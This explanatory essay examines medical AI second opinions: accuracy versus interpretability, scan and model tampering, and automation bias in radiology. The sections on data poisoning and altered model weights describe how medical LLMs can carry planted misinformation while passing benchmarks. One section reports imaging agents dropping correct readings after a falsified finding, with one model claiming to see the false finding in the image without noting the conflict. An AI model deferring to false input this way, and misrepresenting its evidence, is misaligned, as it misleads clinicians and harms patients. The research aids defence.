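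Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo caution that a coherent explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so a clinician may not be able to judge the system's understanding from the reasons it gives. A model can also give a thorough answer without identifying what matters most. In another study they review, physicians wrote five difficult cases and weighted each point that a good answer should contain. The models covered 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes points but only 32% to 42% of those essential to the patient's safety.

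### The case for judging a system by its accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that doctors can do without an explanation of how a system works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues mainly against his *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), but first sets out his argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. Patients took these drugs because they worked. On this view, an AI that has proved accurate should be accepted for the same reason.

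Preferring an interpretable system, whose workings a person can follow, may also lead to more deaths. Suppose an opaque system finds 900 of every 1,000 cancers and an interpretable one finds 850. A hospital that buys the interpretable system will miss 50 more cancers in every 1,000. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the loss of accuracy.

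Others add that a doctor can't inspect a colleague's mind either. People are often mistaken about why they reached a judgement and make up reasons afterwards. An explanation that sounds right can also be wrong. Doctors once gave encainide and flecainide to people who had had heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a warning of sudden death. The reasoning was plausible, and the harm became clear only when a large trial, published in 1989, found that patients on the drugs died more often than those on a placebo.

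Recent results strengthen the case that diagnostic AI is accurate. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, 2026), from Jakob Kather's team at TU Dresden and other institutions, presents MIRA, an LLM-based system that works inside a simulated hospital record. MIRA questions the patient, orders tests, interprets the results and makes a diagnosis. The cases came from the records of real emergency patients at a US hospital, and a second AI played each patient, using only information from the record.

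On 311 of these cases, MIRA's diagnosis was right 87.8% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Four experienced specialists working under the same conditions reached 78.1%, and a mixed team of residents and specialists reached 71.1%. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI reasoning model outperformed two experienced physicians overall on real emergency records from a Boston hospital. The model had only the written record, and at each stage it had the same limited information as the physicians.

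MIRA runs on GPT-4o and o1-preview, two of the models that scored lower than attending physicians in the script concordance study. Someone who agrees with London could conclude that the script concordance test measures a skill that matters little in practice, since a system built on these models beat specialists at diagnosis.

But MIRA's cases may not have called for that skill. In the published peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a referee noted that the study left out patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous. Each remaining patient had one of eight conditions. Another referee objected that the simulated patient was a "perfect historian", because its answers came from a tidy summary that a doctor had written after the diagnosis was known. The records are also publicly available, so the models may have been trained on them. In that case, 87.8%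 would be an upper limit on MIRA's performance with new patients rather than an estimate of it.

MIRA also ordered 51% of the available blood tests, compared with roughly 28% to 35% for the physicians. A referee raised this as a concern but was satisfied when the team showed that the excess was limited to blood tests, which are cheap and do little harm, and did not include scans. Some of MIRA's advantage over the physicians may still come from having more test results.

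The comparison still has some value because the physicians worked on the same cases with the same simulated patients, and the simulation's tidiness should have helped them too. Kather's team says prospective studies in real hospitals are needed to establish whether the system generalises.

### Whether accuracy carries over to the next patient

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with aspirin is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems, but they deny that it settles which system a hospital should prefer.

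One of their arguments is practical. Experts tend to reject algorithms they find opaque, especially after seeing one make a mistake. If radiologists ignore the system that finds 900 cancers and use the one that finds 850, the less accurate system saves more people. London could answer that the radiologists should change their minds. Hatherley and colleagues reply that developers have a reason to respect a preference this widespread, even if it is only a prejudice.

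Some researchers also doubt that hospitals have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match opaque ones, particularly on data such as age, blood pressure and test results. Caruana's pneumonia model supports her argument. The question is more open for images, although some interpretable image models lose little accuracy.

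Critics mainly argue that accuracy in a test doesn't guarantee better health for patients. Doctors may misread the output, and hospitals may act on it in ways that nobody tested. Shortcuts are a further reason for doubt, because a system that relies on them can lose its accuracy on new patients. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a system that was accurate for past patients will be accurate and useful for the next one.

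The comparison with drugs looks weaker when the question is put this way. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, and patients' bodies don't change when a hospital buys new equipment, so aspirin will probably work on the next patient too, whatever its mechanism. The scanner reader's accuracy came from how one hospital used its machines, and that could change in a week. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas most tests of diagnostic AI compare its answers with a diagnosis already on record.

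London's argument still holds for an AI that has gone through something like a drug trial. If a system stays accurate across hospitals with different machines and patients, it probably isn't relying on a fragile shortcut. The asthma pattern shows why such a trial would have to let hospitals act on the output. Most hospitals would have given asthma patients with pneumonia intensive care, so tests on past records could have confirmed their low risk scores at each of these hospitals. A trial would have exposed the danger only by sending some of these patients home, which would have put them at risk. Doctors spotted the problem without a trial because they could read the rule.

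Even thorough testing gives a doctor an average accuracy, which may not apply to her patient. MIRA was 88.9% accurate on the full set of more than 500 cases, but 98.6% accurate for appendicitis and 72.4% for pneumonia. If she knows those figures, she can give its agreement less weight when the suspected disease is pneumonia. For a rare disease, or a patient with two diseases at once, there may be no figure. She then has to judge whether the system's past accuracy applies, and knowing what the system responds to would help.

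Developers try to show that an opaque system understands the disease by using methods that explain its output after the fact, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the score. Hatherley and colleagues object that these explanations only approximate what the system computes and leave much of it out. A highlighted corner could reveal that the system is identifying the scanner rather than the disease. But if the highlight falls on the lung, the doctor still can't tell whether the system is responding to a tumour or to the scar beside it.

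## The assumption that nobody has tampered with the system

A hospital can show through thorough testing that a system responds to tumours rather than to scars or the scanner used. The results apply only if the software is the version the hospital tested and the scan on the screen is the one the scanner produced. Security specialists call this integrity, which means that nobody has made unauthorised changes since the data was captured or the software approved.

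An AI second opinion depends on the integrity of a whole chain, and tampering at different points misleads different people.

| Link in the chain | Example of tampering | Who is misled |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Someone adds a tumour to a CT scan | The doctor and the AI |
| Patient's record | Someone changes an earlier report | Both, if both use the record |
| Training data | Someone plants examples with wrong labels | The AI |
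| Model | Someone swaps the model for an altered copy | The AI |
| Text given to an LLM | Someone inserts a false finding | The LLM, and the doctor if she reads the same text |
| Displayed result | Someone changes the score before it reaches the screen | The doctor, though the AI was right |

Accidents can corrupt the same links, as the mismatched codes in QRISK2 did. But a software fault affects whichever patients trigger it, and some of its results may look absurd. Someone who tampers deliberately can choose the patient, make the change plausible and avoid the checks that the hospital is known to run. So a good record on accidental faults is weak evidence of how well a hospital would withstand tampering.

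### Altered scans that mislead doctor and machine together

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, used neural networks to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists read 100 scans, 70 altered and 30 authentic. They read the first 80 without knowing that any were altered. In this round, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and called the patient healthy in 94% of the scans with tumours removed. They were right in 59 of their 60 readings of the round's authentic scans, so carelessness does not explain their errors.

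The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them the last 20 scans. The radiologists still mistook added tumours for real ones 60% of the time and missed removed tumours 87% of the time. These figures come from only five scans of each kind, or 15 readings, and another part of the paper gives 70% and 90%. The warning seems to have helped with added tumours but made little difference to removals. That makes sense, because a suspicious radiologist can examine an added tumour, while a removed one leaves only normal-looking lung.

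In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a model to detect breast cancer on mammograms, then altered its test images to remove signs of cancer or add them to healthy breasts. The model had classified 363 of the original images correctly, but it misdiagnosed 251 of these (69.1%) after they were altered. It was wrong on 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer added.

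Five breast radiologists tried to tell real mammograms from altered ones. Each identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and their success did not seem to depend on experience. Some also mistook many real images for fakes. After a training session with pairs of real and altered images, two of the five recognised more fakes, two did about as well as before and the least experienced did worse.

For second opinions, the most important part of the mammography study is Zhou and colleagues' distinction between alterations too faint for a person to see and alterations that visibly change the tissue in the image. The first kind can still change the software's output, but a radiologist who sees healthy tissue next to a cancer alert has a reason to investigate. With the second kind, she sees a tumour where the software marks one, so each seems to confirm the other.

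The model in this study was not malfunctioning. It described the altered images well, but those images no longer accurately showed the patients. When the researchers counted whatever an altered image showed as the right answer, the model's AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on the real images.

Zhou and colleagues did not ask the radiologists for a diagnosis, so their results can't show how often doctor and machine would have made the same mistake. The CT study gives some idea, because Mirsky and colleagues also ran a prize-winning lung cancer AI on the scans. The unwarned radiologists read 30 scans with added tumours. The AI reported cancer in all 30 and the radiologists did so in 89 of 90 readings, so doctor and AI agreed on a nonexistent cancer 89 times. For removed tumours, the paper's table shows that the AI judged 26 of 30 scans cancer-free and the radiologists did so in 81 of 90 readings,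 or 90%, slightly below the 94% in the paper's summary. Doctor and AI must therefore both have been wrong in at least 69 of those 90 readings.

This is an extreme form of the shared errors discussed earlier. Even if the doctor and the AI learned from different cases, they can both be wrong because they are reading the same false image. A second radiologist or another vendor's AI would have the same problem if given the same file.

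Both studies are old, and neither used a current commercial product. The altered mammograms also had much lower resolution than the originals. But newer image generators need no specialist training and have not made fakes easier to spot.

*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at real X-rays and X-rays made by ChatGPT. Blum's *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026) reports that seven of the 17 mentioned AI-generated images before they were told to expect any. Once they knew, they classified about 75% of the images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that their diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake X-rays, which for the fakes means they identified the disease the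 image was meant to show.

A fake image is harder to detect when it is generated from a real one. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, four radiologists judged whether chest X-rays were real or synthetic. They identified 56.1% of the fakes generated from a text description alone, but 34.0% of those generated from a text description and a real person's normal X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, one of which is a fake of the harder kind. At these rates, radiologists who checked every image for signs of fakery would have about a one-in-three chance of catching it, and would mistake about 760 real X-rays for fakes.

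### Corrupted training data and false findings

Tampering with the training data does not alter the scan, so the doctor can still read it correctly. But the tampering can affect every patient whose case goes through the system, and ordinary tests may not detect it.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on a large collection of text that developers use to train LLMs. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), or one in every 100,000, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as uncorrupted models on the standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose its LLM by those scores would have had no warning of the tampering.

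An altered copy of a finished model can pass tests too. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of an LLM's internal numbers planted false medical facts in it but preserved its performance on other medical tasks.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and concluded that a very large training set doesn't dilute a few bad examples. On their reading, an attack's success depends on the number of corrupted examples rather than their share of the total, and a few hundred can be enough. They estimate that a hospital would often need six to twelve months to notice the tampering, partly because the resulting errors could look like ordinary bias or a change in the patient population. The numbers of examples come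 from experiments, but the detection times are the researchers' own estimates, and nobody has measured them in a hospital.

If corrupted training data has taught the system to ignore a certain kind of tumour, the doctor's own reading still offers some protection. If she finds such a tumour, she will see that the software disagrees, but if she misses it, the blank screen will reassure her, even though it would be blank whether or not the tumour was there. For that kind of tumour, the software's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it provides no evidence that she is right.

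False text in a patient's record can also mislead an LLM. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested imaging agents, LLMs that can look at a scan and use other software to analyse it. The agent first answered a yes-or-no question about an image, then received a false finding and answered again.

The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, answered 13 of the cases correctly from the image alone. It gave up 10 of those 13 correct answers when the false finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and one when the finding came from an analysis tool. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave up most of its correct answers either way.

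The agents almost never mentioned the conflict in their explanations. In one case, Opus 5 had described both sides of the diaphragm as normally curved. After the false claim, it said the same image showed a loss of that curve, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A doctor who saw only the second answer would think the model had confirmed the finding from the image.

This was a pilot with 20 cases and models from a single company, and no doctors took part. The two kinds of false finding differed in more than their source, since one was a sentence in the conversation and the other was data the model had requested. The experiment therefore can't show that the word "radiologist" made the difference. But it suggests how one false sentence in a record could produce agreement between a doctor and an LLM, because both read it and the LLM then reports seeing the false finding in the scan.

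### How likely is tampering?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker changing a patient's diagnosis by altering a scan or a diagnostic AI in a working hospital. Mirsky and colleagues altered CT scans inside a hospital's live network, but this was a security test. Abtahi and colleagues describe their attack scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents". According to Blum, Mickael Tordjman, who led the study of ChatGPT's X-rays, also said that hackers may try to use fake medical data "in the future".

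People have falsified diagnostic results without this technology. In 2014 a former technician at Perry Hospital in Georgia, US, pleaded guilty after entering normal results under radiologists' names for almost 1,300 mammograms that no radiologist had read. She had fallen behind with her work. An AI second opinion might have helped in that case, because the images were genuine and only the reports were false.

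Cyberattacks on hospitals are common, and most steal data or lock systems until someone pays. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and delayed thousands of appointments and operations. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood result had contributed to a patient's death. Such attacks do harm through missing results, but doctors know the results are missing, so they aren't misled into trusting wrong ones.

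Criminals who want money have little reason to alter diagnoses, since locking the system gets a hospital's attention much faster. Researchers suggest more specialised motives. UPMC (2021), the medical centre where some of the mammography researchers work, mentions health care providers committing insurance fraud and companies seeking better clinical trial results. Mirsky and colleagues add blackmail, sabotage and attempts to force a politician out of office. Tordjman worries about lawsuits over fabricated fractures.

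The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring, because successful tampering would look like an ordinary diagnosis or an ordinary mistake. Still, a doctor can reasonably treat tampering as rare. In the worked example with independent errors, the doctor and the AI both called 152 of 1,000 patients positive, and eight of those were healthy. Altering one scan in every 100,000 to show the disease would add about 0.01 of a patient to the eight. The probability of disease would still round to 94.7%, so ordinary errors matter far more to almost every patient.

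An average like this doesn't apply to someone an attacker has singled out, such as a head of state or a person whose large insurance claim depends on one X-ray.

### What would reveal it

A digital signature is the most direct check on a scan. The scanner computes a code from the image and a secret key, and the viewing software can verify that the image still matches the code. Changing one pixel breaks the match. The standard format for medical images already has a field for such signatures, but in 2019 Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital's image system use it. One supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals didn't encrypt images inside their networks either, because this was "not common practice". In 2026, RSNA still lists signatures at the moment of capture among the recommended safeguards, along with invisible watermarks, although watermarks add noise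 to an image that a doctor has to read.

A digital signature shows that nobody has changed the image since the scanner signed it. It can't show that the image belongs to the right patient, and it offers no protection if the viewing software doesn't check it.

Access logs record who opened or changed a file, and they can expose an outsider or an odd pattern, such as one account editing reports at night. They are less useful against insiders. Abtahi and colleagues think the most realistic threat is staff who contribute training data as part of their jobs, and this work would look routine in a log.

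Earlier scans can help too. An entirely fabricated X-ray will probably differ from the patient's older ones in the shape of the ribs or the heart, and Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to catch a fully replaced image from the patient's history. An altered scan is harder to catch this way because it keeps the patient's own anatomy, and the disease that looks new could have developed since the last scan.

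What happens after the diagnosis depends on whether someone added a tumour to the scan or removed one. The radiologists in the CT study thought that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all of them needed some follow-up. A biopsy or a fresh scan would probably show that there was no tumour, but by then the patient would have been frightened and perhaps injured. When someone has removed a tumour from the scan, neither reader finds a tumour and nobody orders another test, so the tampering may go unnoticed until the patient has symptoms.

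A hospital could check the software itself by running the fixed set of old cases suggested earlier, which would reveal many unauthorised changes to a model. This would miss corruption that was already present when the hospital recorded the first scores, or that affects only a kind of case missing from the set. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the system with its own earlier versions and with other vendors' models, and having people review the cases where the outputs differ. They have not tested the proposal or worked out its cost. Alber and colleagues checked LLM answers against a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Judging by their accuracy figures, about a fifth of what the method flagged was harmless.

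### What regulators require

Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required a manufacturer that wants to sell a device with software that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, list the device's software components, and provide security updates. The rule does not cover devices already on sale then unless the manufacturer applies to the FDA again, for example because of a major change. Separately, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data and to protect the data from improper alteration.

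These rules mostly concern access to devices and records. A network can be secure while the model running on it has learned from corrupted data. Abtahi and colleagues say regulators rarely require developers to test a medical AI against deliberate manipulation. They also argue that privacy laws can make such manipulation harder to find by limiting how far hospitals can compare patients' data with one another. The FDA named data poisoning as a threat in draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in January 2025, but guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

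The EU's AI Act is more explicit. It will require high-risk systems, which include many diagnostic tools, to have measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Those measures would do little about an altered scan that the model reads correctly. Protecting the scan is largely up to the hospital, and a radiologist usually can't tell from her screen whether the image has been checked for changes since the scanner took it.

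## Automation bias in reading scans and slides

Even if a hospital can vouch for both the scan and the software, the software will be wrong about some patients. The last of the five assumptions is that the clinician would notice these errors and overrule the software. Researchers were already testing this in breast screening 20 years ago, with the older kind of computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious parts of a mammogram.

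CAD marks were meant to prevent oversights, but they may have made readers more likely to miss cancers that CAD failed to mark. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers looked at 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, and decided whether to recall each woman. They had CAD's output for every case, and it was wrong for half of the cancers, which is unusually often. Another 19 readers judged the same mammograms without CAD. The readers with CAD found fewer of the cancers on average, and the gap was widest for those that CAD had failed to mark correctly. This suggests that readers weren't searching the film as usual before looking at the marks, because an unmarked cancer would then have been no harder to find than without CAD.

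Because these were two separate groups, the experiment can't show that anyone missed a cancer they would have found alone. Showing that requires the same people to read the same mammograms with and without CAD, and even then an average can hide the harm. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a set of CAD readings in which a standard analysis found no net effect. A closer look by Alberdi's group found that CAD had helped in some cases and hindered in others, depending on the difficulty of the case and the reader's skill at finding cancers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) presents a method for detecting such effects, developed using the work of 50 professionals who had each read 180 mammograms with and without CAD.

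In another comparison, reported in Patient Care's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, radiologists working without CAD found 82.7% of the cancers it marked, and 83.1% when they worked with it. For cancers that CAD didn't mark, their detection rate fell from 37.4% without it to 30.1% with it. Correct marks added almost nothing because radiologists saw most of those cancers anyway, but with CAD they missed about a fifth of the unmarked cancers they would otherwise have found.

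### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. How much weight advice deserves depends on its likelihood ratio. If an output should double the odds of disease and a doctor acts as though it multiplied them by nine, she is biased, even if the output is right. A doctor who follows wrong advice isn't necessarily biased. If she reads 70% of a certain kind of scan correctly and the software reads 95% correctly, it usually makes sense for her to follow the software, even though it will occasionally mislead her.

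Besides omission errors, automation bias leads to commission errors, in which a doctor follows wrong advice. For example, a radiologist might report a harmless blood vessel as disease because the software outlined it.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with anchoring on whatever one learns first. The anchor can be an AI's output, but it can also be a colleague's note or the radiologist's own first impression. If she reads the scan before she sees the output, anchoring makes her less likely to follow the AI. Complacency means checking less carefully because the system has usually been right. It does no harm when the software is right, and when the software is wrong it mostly leads to omission errors. A doctor can also make the same mistake as the software without being influenced by it, as happened in many of the lung pathology readings.

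Researchers who know what each reader concluded alone can calculate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. Counting only cases where the AI was wrong,

switch rate = (cases right alone but wrong with the AI) / (cases right alone)

In the lung pathology study, the switch rate was 12 out of 34, or about a third. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents (doctors in specialist training) in breast imaging, uses a looser measure, counting any response that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

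The switch rate measures the harm done by wrong advice, but whether the reader was unreasonable to listen to the AI also depends on how often its advice corrects her mistakes.

### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Current AI finds more cancers than the old CAD did, but when it misses one, readers may still overlook a cancer they would have found alone. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 cases alone and the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone (about ten cancers) to 39% with the AI (five or six).

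An eye tracker showed that, on the cancers the AI missed, the readers' gaze settled on a point 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane takes this as the explanation, writing that "the visual search itself contracted". But a drop of about 6% seems too small to account for the loss of nearly half the cancers. Some readers may well have looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless.

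The readers' results on healthy women make the study harder to interpret. On the mammograms of 14 healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. One possible reason the false marks made readers more accurate is that the AI marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers more than the mark alarmed them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three such marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

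In the AI round, readers became less inclined to recall both women with a cancer the AI had missed and women with a false mark. This general shift, rather than a failure to search, could explain part of the lost sensitivity.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found the same shift in a much larger set of mammograms, from 379 women with cancer and 379 without. Three breast radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read the mammograms in pairs and discussed any that either had flagged. They did this without AI, then again with it at least six weeks later. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

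| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

On both measures, the radiologists' readings moved towards the AI's. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. Reporting only the net loss would understate how many women the AI's output harmed.

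In the AI round, the radiologists changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Most of the findings they dropped were ones they had placed in category 3, the doubtful middle of BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammogram reports. They dropped between 30% and 48% of category 3 findings, but no more than 10% of those in the more suspicious categories 4 and 5. They seem to have taken the lack of a strong AI score as a reason to dismiss findings they were already unsure about.

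Of these 168 readings, 111 were of healthy women and 57 of women with cancer, so dropping the finding was right about two times in three. In ordinary screening, where about one woman in 100 has cancer, a far larger share of doubtful findings would be harmless. A radiologist who lets the software decide such cases may therefore be relying on it about the right amount, even though some women will miss an early diagnosis as a result.

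### Wrong suggestions and false marks

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The screen showed a suggested category for each mammogram, presented as coming from an AI system that didn't actually exist. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

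| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the experts misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The least experienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that this group typically rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, which fits the finding that people defer to a system when they trust it more than themselves.

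The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists, often the first figure people cite about automation bias, is the difference between their accuracy with correct suggestions and their accuracy with wrong ones. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the drop doesn't show how often a wrong suggestion changed a rating that would have been correct. Suppose these radiologists would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own. Correct suggestions would then have raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30, and the 60-point drop would combine both effects.

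The inexperienced radiologists did not simply copy the AI's suggestions either. They wrongly rated about four-fifths of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, but also a fifth of those with a right one. From the percentages in the table, they averaged about 62% correct, and the very experienced group about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have got 28 of the 40 mammograms right, or 70%, which is better than the inexperienced group did.

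The experiment also differs from practice in that the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a hospital would accept, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The researchers also chose which cases the AI got wrong, whereas a real system's errors tend to fall on cases that are hard for radiologists too, so radiologists would have fewer correct answers for the AI to overturn. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) notes that the category isn't a diagnosis, though it does determine what happens next.

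Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoid two of these problems in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* by using a real AI product's mistakes and having every radiologist read each scan once with the software and once without. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 scans of the brain's arteries. In ten scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. The other ten contained real aneurysms that it had marked correctly. The two readings of each scan were at least four weeks apart. In each session, half of the scans came with the software, so practice can't explain the results, whereas it might if the AI round always came second.

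The radiologists rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). For the arteries with false marks, each group of three radiologists gave 30 ratings with the software and 30 without.

| Radiologists | Rated 1 without AI | Rated 1 with AI | MRI follow-ups advised without AI | MRI follow-ups advised with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 (63.3%) | 7 (23.3%) | 9 | 21 |
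| Moderately experienced | 18 (60.0%) | 14 (46.7%) | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 (63.3%) | 19 (63.3%) | 8 | 6 |

With the false mark, the inexperienced radiologists changed at least 12 of their 19 confident and correct ratings, or 63%. Some of these changes were only from "certainly not" to "likely not", which still counts as the right answer. The extra follow-up scans matter more to patients because each one means another appointment and months of worry about an aneurysm that isn't there.

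The very experienced radiologists showed no such change, but there were only three. Five of Dratsch's experts had an average of nearly 11 years' experience and did follow wrong suggestions, so experience alone doesn't determine whether radiologists follow them. The tasks also differed. A neuroradiologist can see that a marked vessel is a loop, whereas choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories often requires judgement.

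The same software helped the beginners find real aneurysms. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, and they read faster. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but that could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm, and the radiologists' comments suggest that this could be the greater danger. Many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the product to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have left unmarked. Two said they would order follow-up for a mark they doubted, because of the legal risk. Neither would be misreading the scan. They would be relying on the software without trusting it, which is different from automation bias.

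### Is the bias specific to machines?

The term "automation bias" suggests that doctors defer to advice because it comes from a machine. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* by changing only the label on the advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but half of the doctors read that it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

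Wrong advice lowered accuracy in both groups of doctors, and it made no significant difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague. Radiologists rated the same advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but this scepticism was not accompanied by a significant difference in accuracy. Telling radiologists to be sceptical of AI may therefore do little good.

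Gaube and colleagues conclude that doctors have a general tendency to agree with advice, perhaps because a suggested diagnosis anchors them and they then look for features that fit it. If so, much of what researchers call automation bias would also occur with a human second reader whose opinion the doctor saw first. Breast screening programmes that have two people read each scan independently already guard against this. The usual difference between a colleague and an AI is timing, since doctors tend to ask a colleague after looking at the scan themselves, while an AI's output is often on the screen from the start.

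The experiment is a limited test of this idea. Accuracy was slightly higher with the human label in both groups. The difference could easily be chance, but the study doesn't rule out a small effect. The "AI" advice read like a colleague's opinion because a colleague had written it, and a score of 93 or a coloured outline might affect doctors differently. Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so the study can't provide a switch rate.

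It is also weaker evidence about individual doctors than it appears. Among the radiologists, 28% were wrong on both X-rays with wrong advice and 28% were right on both. Gaube and colleagues describe the first group as consistently susceptible and the second as consistently critical. But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each of these X-rays right, 25% would be wrong on both and 25% right on both, which is close to the observed figures. Two such cases per doctor are too few to tell whether some doctors are consistently susceptible, which may be why none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted susceptibility.

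### What happens when errors are rare

In nearly all of these experiments, doctors saw far more AI errors than they would at work. The experiments in which readers also judged the cases without AI allow a rough estimate of the switch rate.

| Study | Share of cases where the AI was wrong | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 50% | At least 63% (any change from "certainly no aneurysm") |
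| Taib and colleagues, cancers the AI missed | 47% | About 45% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Unknown, no reading without advice |
| Gaube and colleagues | 25% | Unknown, no reading without advice |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, cancers the AI missed | 18% | Between 33% and 85% |
| Lung pathology study | 2% | 35% |

The figure for Taib's study comes from the fall in the median, so it is a net loss. The range for the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues is wide because they didn't report how many of the AI's 118 missed cancers the radiologists had found alone. That number must be at least 46, because the radiologists found 307 cancers and the AI found 261. If the AI had missed all 39 cancers that the radiologists later lost, the switch rate lies between 39/118 and 39/46. None of these studies had a comparison group that read the cases twice without AI, so all the rates include some changes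 that would have happened anyway.

There is little reason to expect the switch rate to stay the same when errors become rarer, so hospitals cannot assume that harm will fall in proportion to the errors. When a third or a half of the outputs are wrong, an attentive reader can work out that the system is unreliable and discount it, but a radiologist who has seen it correctly mark nothing on a thousand scans has no such warning.

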